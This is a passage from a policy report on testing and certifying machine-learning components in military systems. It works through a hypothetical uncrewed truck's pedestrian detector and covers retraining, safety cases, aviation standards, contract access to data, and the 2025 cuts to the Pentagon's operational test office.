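| Rejection of altered files | Still counts | Repeat |
| Search for poisoned images | Repeat on the old and new images together | Still counts |
| Trial with the attack jacket | Repeat, with a pattern made for the new version | Still counts if decisions are unchanged |

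The effect of a new training set on the monitor is easy to overlook. If the monitor checks whether an image is familiar by comparing it with the training images, a new training set changes which images count as familiar.

The overall score in a regression test can hide new failures. Suppose the team replays 1,000 recorded encounters, and the old detector misses 30 people while the retrained one misses 20. The retrained version fixed 22 of the old misses but added 12 new ones. Nine of those 12 are among the 100 crouching people in the recordings, so the miss rate for that group rose from 2% to 11%. The team finds this only if it compares the two versions encounter by encounter and sets a limit for each group in advance.

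Replaying the old version's known failures shows only whether the developers have repaired them, so the team also has to search from the beginning for the new version's worst failures.

Frequent retraining also makes it more likely that some version will pass its trial by luck. If developers submit twenty versions that each miss one person in 1,000, and each is tested on 3,000 new encounters, the chance that at least one version misses no one is about 64%, compared with 5% for a single version. A certifier should therefore ask how many versions failed before this one passed. Testers also need to withhold some recordings from the developers, as they do with independent test data, and replace them regularly.

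### When old results still count

Sometimes a program can carry old evidence over to a new version by measuring how the two differ. The new version can miss a person only if the old version also missed that person, or if the old one would have braked and the new one does not. Therefore

new miss rate ≤ old miss rate + rate at which stops turn into misses

Suppose the old trials support a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. The team replays 30,000 randomly chosen recordings of real encounters through the changed model and finds no case where a stop became a miss. By the 3/n rule, such changes occur in at most 1 in 10,000 encounters, so the new miss rate is at most 1.1 in 1,000. Each bound has 95% confidence, so their sum has at least 90%. A computer can do the replay overnight, whereas 30,000 new trials would take three and a half months.

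This method suits a patch, which should change almost no decisions, but it rarely works for retraining. If retraining turns 60 of 30,000 stops into misses, the second term alone is about 1 in 500, twice the old bound, so the new version needs its own trials. The method also depends on recordings from the roads where the trucks will drive.

Official guidance leaves the decision to recertify a changed model to judgment. The Department of Defense notes in its AI test guidebook that accreditation includes judging which revised models need revalidation, but gives no criteria for that judgment. The Ministry of Defence makes the risk owner responsible for understanding a retrained model's known errors and limits before anyone reuses it. It also requires new proof of satisfactory performance after substantive changes to the host system, such as a new processor or operating system. *Finding Common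 Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, reports that in European civil aviation, a change to the computer that runs a model requires an impact analysis to identify which objectives need reassessment, and that the earlier certification does not carry over automatically.

For the truck, the authorizing official and the safety authority would each decide whether their own approval still applies. If one accepted the new version and the other rejected it, the truck would have to keep the old version.

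### Continuous authorization and periodic safety approval

Under a continuous authorization, an official approves the way a program builds, checks and monitors its software instead of approving each update separately. This suits security because new flaws appear constantly and delaying a repair is risky. The Ministry of Defence also asks for continuous assurance of security and suggests that systems may have to monitor and defend themselves. A safety approval, by contrast, usually covers one configuration in stated conditions, and an authority reviews it at set intervals or after a change.

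With monitoring, security staff can learn within minutes that a file has changed or that a computer lacks a patch. A rise in the detector's miss rate takes much longer to show. Suppose ten trucks together encounter 500 people a day, and an update raises the miss rate from 1 to 2 in 1,000. Over 30 days, the trucks would miss about 30 people instead of 15. That difference is large enough to notice, but by then about 15 more people would have walked in front of a truck that did not detect them. Most misses leave no record unless the scanner or the soldier stops the truck, so the staff might count only a fraction of them.

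If a function could kill someone, monitoring it in service therefore can't replace testing it before release. The Ministry of Defence also warns that continuous release cycles can be a problem for dependable systems, because developers plan and code the next release while others are still testing earlier ones.

A program could still avoid a full safety review for every update by agreeing on classes of change in advance. A patch that alters no decision in the replay could be released immediately. A retrained detector would be released only after the group tests and a new search for worst cases, and a new camera or a new country would require a review of the whole case. Kapusta and colleagues' recommendations would allow such rules. They call for the program to decide in advance what a change request must contain, who reviews it and how to check that every truck has the right version. They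 treat retraining as a common kind of modification, and they call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes, and whenever someone identifies an unanticipated risk.

### British safety cases

The approaches described so far differ in how much weight they give to the final argument. British defence practice gives it a lot of weight, requiring the responsible organisation to argue that its system is safe for a stated use rather than only complete the tasks a standard lists. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4* (2024) covers both safety cases and the risks of managing change.

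The ministry's policy on dependable AI adds requirements for learned components. Engineers can't trace a requirement to learned parameters, so teams must instead show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the requirement's intent. A separate team checks the model with its own verification data. The tests must include realistic edge cases and show safe behaviour outside the approved conditions.

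The British approach suits the truck's detector better than the American requirement for code analysis, because the team can argue from evidence that exists. It also makes it easier for the team to convince itself that the detector is safe enough. The team may argue that the AI adds no more risk than whatever it replaces, so it could compare the detector with a human driver on the same road. That comparison needs good data on how often drivers hit people there, and it can favour the truck if the team picks a year when drivers hit unusually many people.

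The policy forbids teams from using AI, whatever argument they make for it, if the uncertainty about the assurance itself is too great for the application. The ministry doesn't specify how much uncertainty is too much. It describes the whole document as "the aiming point or ideal end state", since many of the supporting tools were still in development in November 2024.

The policy was still in force in 2025, when the Ministry of Defence called it the principal framework for adopting AI safely and responsibly. The ministry promised to review it at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. Its second part, which contains the detailed guidance, is not public. The ministry's outside advisers had already suggested that safety cases might need to be "dynamically reassessed" (Ministry of Defence, *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024*, 2024).

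### Arguing for what one already believes

The main criticism of assurance cases is that their authors set out to show that a system is safe, and so tend to find evidence that it is. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review later found that the people involved in its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. *CoDefeater* (2024) cites the crash as an example of this confirmation bias.

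Supporters of assurance cases acknowledge the danger of confirmation bias, which *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls "a natural concern". The paper considers competent outside reviewers a good defence, but notes that they usually take part only occasionally, mostly near the end. It therefore recommends searching systematically for doubts throughout the work and keeping a written record of them, much as safety engineers do for hazards. It also recommends a countercase, which is an assurance case for the opposite conclusion.

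A countercase for the truck could easily start from the fact that the same 3,000 clean encounters are compatible with a detector that misses someone every twenty days. The safety team would have to respond with evidence about the scanner and the soldier. This is the weakest part of the safety case, because both may fail in the same dust and darkness as the detector.

It is less clear how often authors record doubts in practice. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) reports a search for papers published between 2004 and 2024, which frequently found partial assurance cases that mentioned no doubts. The search yielded six safety arguments, from ten papers, that did include doubts, and some of these came from the research team's own work. This is weak evidence of bias, since a short published example may leave out doubts that the full case contains, but it does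 suggest that recording them was not routine.

*Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that authors can make a case look stronger by padding it with doubts and then dismissing them, and can manipulate numerical measures of confidence to look rigorous. It recommends recording the reason for each doubt, how serious it is and, above all, why anyone dismissed it. A reviewer of the truck's case could then see whether the team closed the doubt about the maintenance port because it had redesigned the port or because the fielding date had arrived. These records make the reasoning easier to check, but they can't show that the authors looked hard enough for doubts.

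### Learning assurance in civil aviation

Civil aviation puts more weight on how developers built the system. For conventional flight software, they trace each line of code to a requirement and show that their tests exercise all the code. Test coverage is useless for a neural network because, as Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

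The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with learning assurance. Developers do planned, systematic work to show that they have found and corrected the errors in the learning process, so that the model meets its requirements and performs well enough on new inputs. They must document the whole path from raw data to finished model, test the model on independent data and estimate how well it will generalize. They must also show that it performs no worse after moving from the training computers to the smaller computer on the aircraft. This last check would catch the truck's swapped colour channels, described earlier.

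The US civil aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has begun with individual applications. One is a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. The FAA and the company chose a function with little effect on safety and agreed on acceptable evidence before the FAA wrote any general rules.

The FAA is concerned that a planned joint standard emphasizes the development process too much and the deployed model too little. It wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties, such as expected error, sensitivity to small input changes and completeness of the data, and show that the finished system meets them. Retraining makes this concern more pressing. If developers retrain through an approved process, most of the process evidence still applies to the new version, which helps programs that update often. But even a perfectly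 followed process could have produced the toy detector that stopped detecting crouching people, and only tests of the new version would reveal that failure.

The standards bodies SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing the joint standard. Their presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the publication target, after a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. The first edition covers only models that learn from labeled examples and stop learning before use. It also goes no higher than assurance level C, on a scale where A is the most demanding. A function whose failure could kill people would normally rank above C.

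EASA's rules are not final either. EASA made its first proposal, which responds to the European Union's AI Act, in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A second proposal is meant to apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA also took comments until 12 August on separate guidance that extends to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate without a person present (EASA, 2026).

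The joint standard does not cover information security; a separate report, also still a draft, does. A military program that applied the standard to the truck would have a disciplined way to build and document the detector, but no evidence that the trucks on the road still have the version the testers approved.

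## How well does the process work in practice?

A program can produce the evidence described so far only if it involves its testers early, gives them access to the model, and has the people and ranges to run the trials. Independent reviewers have examined these conditions several times since 2023. They studied policies, plans and staffing but not individual certifications, so they can explain why evidence might be missing but not how often a certifier made the wrong decision.

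### What the reviewers found

In 2023 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, published *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems*, a committee's study of how the Air Force tests AI. The committee, which drew heavily on briefings from military test leaders, Pentagon officials and companies, reported that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI or maintaining it in service. One speaker told the committee, "We are not classically trained to do this". The committee concluded that the Air Force could not successfully build AI into its systems without much better testing, but thought most other government organisations were no further ahead.

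The committee traced part of the problem to the traditional order of developmental testing, operational testing and fielding. A machine learning model needs retraining as conditions change, so developmental work continues after fielding and the two phases become harder to separate.

Part of the committee's criticism, that the Pentagon had no formal guidance on testing AI, is out of date because the Pentagon has since issued the AI test guidebook and a manual for operational testers. Neither document shows that the Air Force now has enough trained people or a repeatable process.

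The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked at the whole Pentagon in *Safe and Effective* (2025). It recommends that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers don't miss "hidden AI". It also recommends shared, validated simulation tools and test-range safety rules that account for uncrewed vehicles. Looser rules might make sense for a drone over an empty range but would be harder to justify for the supply truck, which mainly endangers people outside it.

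The most detailed review is GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), which ran from August 2023 to December 2025. Auditors compared the Pentagon's test policies with four practices of leading companies: involving testers early, testing in repeated cycles, using digital models, and collecting users' opinions throughout. They also visited three test organisations and read the documents of eight weapon programs. The policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked the four practices. Officials from nearly half the programs had not asked testers for advice on the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes the contract.

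GAO made 13 recommendations, nearly all for changes to written policy. The Pentagon and the services initially agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy did not accept the report as written, and both the Navy and the Pentagon objected that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays. GAO replied that this was not its intention and clarified the text. In March 2026 GAO still listed all 13 as open, with target dates from the end of 2026 to January 2028.

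New policy may not be enough. The Air Force already requires developmental testers to help write every acquisition strategy, yet its test officials told GAO that programs usually set up their test teams too late.

Programs may also repeat one another's mistakes. GAO reported in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) that Pentagon policy did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI. Officials who lose months to a dispute over training data therefore have no duty under that policy to warn the next program. In June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general began a *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), but the opening memorandum contains no findings.

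### How a contract limits the evidence

The government can't test what it has no right to open, copy or run. For the truck's detector, each right in the contract makes a different kind of evidence possible:

| What the contract lets the government do | Evidence this makes possible | What testers have without it |
|---|---|---|
| Run the detector by itself on government images | Miss rates for thousands of crouching, distant or partly hidden people | Trials with the whole truck, a few hundred at a time |
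| Inspect the training images and their sources | Checks for gaps, near-copies and poisoned data | The developer's own summary |
| Examine the learned parameters | Proofs, and attacks designed with full knowledge of the model | Attacks based on guesses about the model |
| Keep every earlier version | Comparisons of old and new versions, encounter by encounter | A new set of trials after each update |

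More testing can't always make up for a missing right of access. If nobody outside the company may see the training images, a thousand extra road trials won't show whether one of the company's suppliers planted a backdoor. The security official then has to trust the company, treat the unexamined data as a known risk, or refuse the system.

These rights are usually cheaper before the contract is awarded, when several companies are competing and the government can make access a condition of winning. Afterwards, the government has one supplier and a schedule to keep. Air Force testers told GAO that negotiations to get data and models from a contractor had sometimes taken an extra year. Army testers said they often joined too late to get their data needs into the contract and had to go through the program manager instead.

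Even extensive testing by a contractor may be of no use to a certifier. Boeing's T-7A training jet is an example, although it is not an AI case. GAO found that the jet's acquisition strategy did not describe timely access to the contractor's test data and digital model. In February 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Air Force could not use data from hundreds of hours of Boeing's prototype flights.

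GAO's recommendations would only partly solve this problem for learned components. GAO recommends access to digital twins (computer models updated to match a particular system) and digital threads (linked records of the system's design and history), but its recommendations do not mention training data or learned parameters. A service could therefore carry out all 13 and still be unable to investigate a poisoned dataset.

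Companies have legitimate reasons to resist giving the government their models and training data. A detector may contain years of commercial work, and a copy on a government server could be stolen. A contract can address these concerns by letting government testers examine the data at the company's own site, or by letting them send images to the model and receive only its answers. The second arrangement lets testers measure miss rates but not search the training data.

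### People, ranges and repeated tests

Access helps little unless testers can interpret what they find. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the Pentagon's operational and live-fire testing. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls for more expertise in software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI. Test officials told GAO that they struggle to match private-sector pay. Air Force and Navy officials also said that testers depend on each program for money, so a program with a small budget may not buy the digital tools testers need.

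Test ranges also have gaps. DOT&E wants permanent test environments where several uncrewed systems can operate together, and simulated ranges that can run an autonomous system's real software and hardware. The Army has already built digital models of its vehicle test ranges, which let testers change the weather and repeat a run far more often than they could outdoors. For the truck, these models would help most if the Army also paid for matching trials on real roads. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one program's master plan and one detailed test plan because the plans lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

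Test schedules are a more basic problem, because many programs still plan to pass each test only once. Jack Shanahan, the first head of the Pentagon's former Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said at the launch of the CNAS report that AI updates might come "in hours and days, not months and years". In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he suggested that combat units might need their own qualified AI testers, because sending every update back to a central test site would be too slow in a war.

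The earlier trial of 3,000 encounters takes a little over ten days. If the developers retrain the detector every month and repeat the full trial each time, they need about 125 days on the range each year. Weekly retraining would require about 540 days a year, which is impossible with one range and one truck.

Reports can also arrive too late. Officials at the Air Force Test Center told GAO that programs historically had to wait for a signed test report to receive findings. If signing takes six weeks and the developers retrain the detector every month, the report will describe a version they have already replaced.

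The National Academies recommended a short operational test, in a simulator if necessary, before any substantial update to a safety-critical system. They expected later updates to need less testing than early ones. That expectation is plausible for small changes, but testers should shorten the trial of a retrained detector only after comparing the detector with the old version.

### What has changed since 2025

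In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at DOT&E. He wrote in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery. The order limited the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, down from 94 people, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025) reported that Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

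GAO examined the effects between January and June 2026, using staffing records and interviews. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives these figures:

| | Before the order | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 89 (May 2025) | 30 (June 2025), then 45 (January 2026) |
| Programs under oversight | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) |

The list is shorter partly because DOT&E merged some entries and removed programs that no longer met its criteria, not only because of the cuts. Even so, there were about 3.8 programs for each civilian post in January 2026, up from 3.0 before the cuts. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programs outside their expertise, and that the cuts raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt in a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. These staff had lost colleagues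 and may not be neutral, but they are well placed to know which programs now get less attention. GAO's published summary does not identify a fault that reached troops because of the cuts.

None of this directly reduced developmental testing, which a different office oversees under the Pentagon's research and engineering chief. That office has continued to publish advice, including the Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which came out four months after Hegseth's order. Several other changes do affect developmental testing:

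| Change | Operational testing | Developmental testing |
|---|---|---|
| Staff order, May 2025 | Fewer people to oversee it | No direct effect |
| Hegseth's acquisition memorandum, November 2025 | Less oversight and simpler requirements | Less oversight and simpler requirements |
| Cyber test manual, February 2026 | No direct effect | Binding procedures |
| DOT&E's plans, March 2026 | More use of data from earlier tests | Results have to serve more purposes |
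| Policy revisions due by the end of 2026 | New rules | New rules |

The cuts may still affect developmental testing indirectly. DOT&E wants to "greatly reduce, if not eliminate" the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing, and to use evidence from all three. If operational testers have less time to check that evidence, a mistake in a developmental trial is more likely to go unnoticed before fielding. DOT&E also plans to study how recent staff reductions have affected testing across the Pentagon, so developmental testers may have lost staff in other cuts.

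### The argument over speed

Hegseth's case for faster fielding rests on a real problem, slow delivery. GAO found in June 2025 that 79 major weapon programs were expected to take an average of about 12 years to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. These delays leave people without the protection the systems would provide. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, looked for ways to speed up testing in its *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024). GAO describes the report's main proposal as a shift to continuous development and testing. Jones (2025), in *After DOT&E*, also presented the 2025 reorganisation as a chance to combine speed with confidence in weapons.

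It is less clear that testing causes the delays. GAO compares testing to a "canary in the coal mine" because programs often start with unrealistic assumptions and testers later discover the consequences. If GAO is right, less testing would leave the problems undetected without delivering a sound system any sooner.

A model that nobody updates will become less accurate as conditions change and enemies learn to deceive it, and Shanahan thinks it could end up worse than having no AI. This is a good reason to keep testing after fielding, but not to skip testing beforehand. Shanahan also warned that competition with China could lead the Pentagon to test too little and discover failures in battle.

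The two most recent former directors of DOT&E disagree with Hegseth. In *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025) argue that cutting tests can slow adoption, because commanders hesitate to rely on a system whose limits they don't know. They are defending an office they once ran, but they also offer evidence. *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (Schmidt and Guertin, 2026) reports that the simulator the F-35 fighter needed for its operational tests was ready only after manufacturers had built more than 1,000 aircraft, which made the faults that testers then found more expensive to correct.

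The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* argues that the cuts will send troops into combat with poorly tested equipment and cost more than they save. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon had allowed for its four contracts with developers of large AI models.

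Both sides can cite DOT&E's results for fiscal 2025, which cover all kinds of weapons, not only those that use AI. Of 26 evaluations, the office judged the testing fully adequate in 16, about the same share as in the previous nine years. It found 4 of 11 systems effective, or 36%, compared with 53% over those years, but with so few systems, chance alone would produce a result that low about one year in five. A better sign that haste does harm is that in 10 of its 28 reports, DOT&E lacked enough data from early fielding or early tests to judge at least one aspect of performance.

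The two sides also disagree about merging developmental and operational tests. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* objects that the Defense Science Board's proposals would blur two different processes and compromise the results. Schmidt and Guertin would let validated developmental evidence count toward operational findings. Sharing evidence saves range time, but it creates a particular problem for a learned component. Developmental testers normally show engineers the failures so the engineers can fix them, and images used for retraining are no longer independent test data.

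Schmidt and Guertin also suggest that front-line units could try out small updates, as long as the trials are controlled and reversible. That would work for the truck's route planner, since an officer can reject a bad route, but not for the detector on a public road, because a fatal collision cannot be reversed. The unit could instead try a new detector inside a closed depot with a safety driver, or run it alongside the old one without letting it control the brakes.

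Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose ambushes kill one driver a month in crewed supply trucks, and fielding the uncrewed truck six months early would save six drivers but kill two pedestrians. Early fielding would result in four fewer deaths overall, but the truck's risk matrix includes only the pedestrian deaths. The Army's acquisition executive could weigh both before accepting a High risk, but the user representative who must agree represents soldiers, and the process in MIL-STD-882E gives pedestrians no representative.

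### What the public record contains

Few public cases show how developmental testing changed a system with a learned component. One of the better documented is Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to find objects in imagery with AI. A National Academies committee reports that the Air Force went outside the usual acquisition process to add Maven to an intelligence system already in service. One developer later cut the time to evaluate a model from months to hours. That evaluation measured the model's accuracy in isolation, and the committee found that such methods did not yet fully cover the complete system.

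DARPA's AI dogfighting program beat a human pilot in simulation, but live trials revealed an issue that simulation had missed. According to Josh Wallin of CNAS, safety pilots in a real aircraft switched the program off because of the same unusual manoeuvres that had excited its developers. Wallin concluded that operators should join development and testing early. He does not say in this account whether the manoeuvres were dangerous or just unfamiliar, or whether any certifier changed a decision as a result.

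Schmidt and Guertin also mention an AI guidance system that troops fielded before discovering that it failed under electronic jamming. They do not name the system or describe its earlier tests. Testers may have left out jamming, or they may have reported the weakness to an official who accepted it. Those two failures would need different remedies.

None of these accounts follows a learned component from a test result to a certifier's decision. Hazard databases, safety confirmations and authorization packages would show those steps, but programs rarely publish them, both to keep enemies from learning where a system is weak and to protect companies' commercial secrets.

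Congress has tried to keep some test results open. Senator Warren's office (2026) pointed out in August that when DOT&E's director sends Congress a classified or restricted report, the law also requires an unclassified version. This requirement doesn't cover the developmental records that certifiers use.

Nobody outside the Pentagon can calculate how often developmental testing has stopped an unsafe learned component. If the public record contains no refusals, the tests may be working well, the certifiers may be lenient, or programs may be withdrawing weak systems before certifiers decide on them. Outsiders also can't compare certifications from before and after the 2025 changes. DOT&E at least publishes how many systems it evaluated and how many it found effective. A similar annual count of learned components submitted, approved, restricted and rejected would reveal little about any one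 system's weaknesses.
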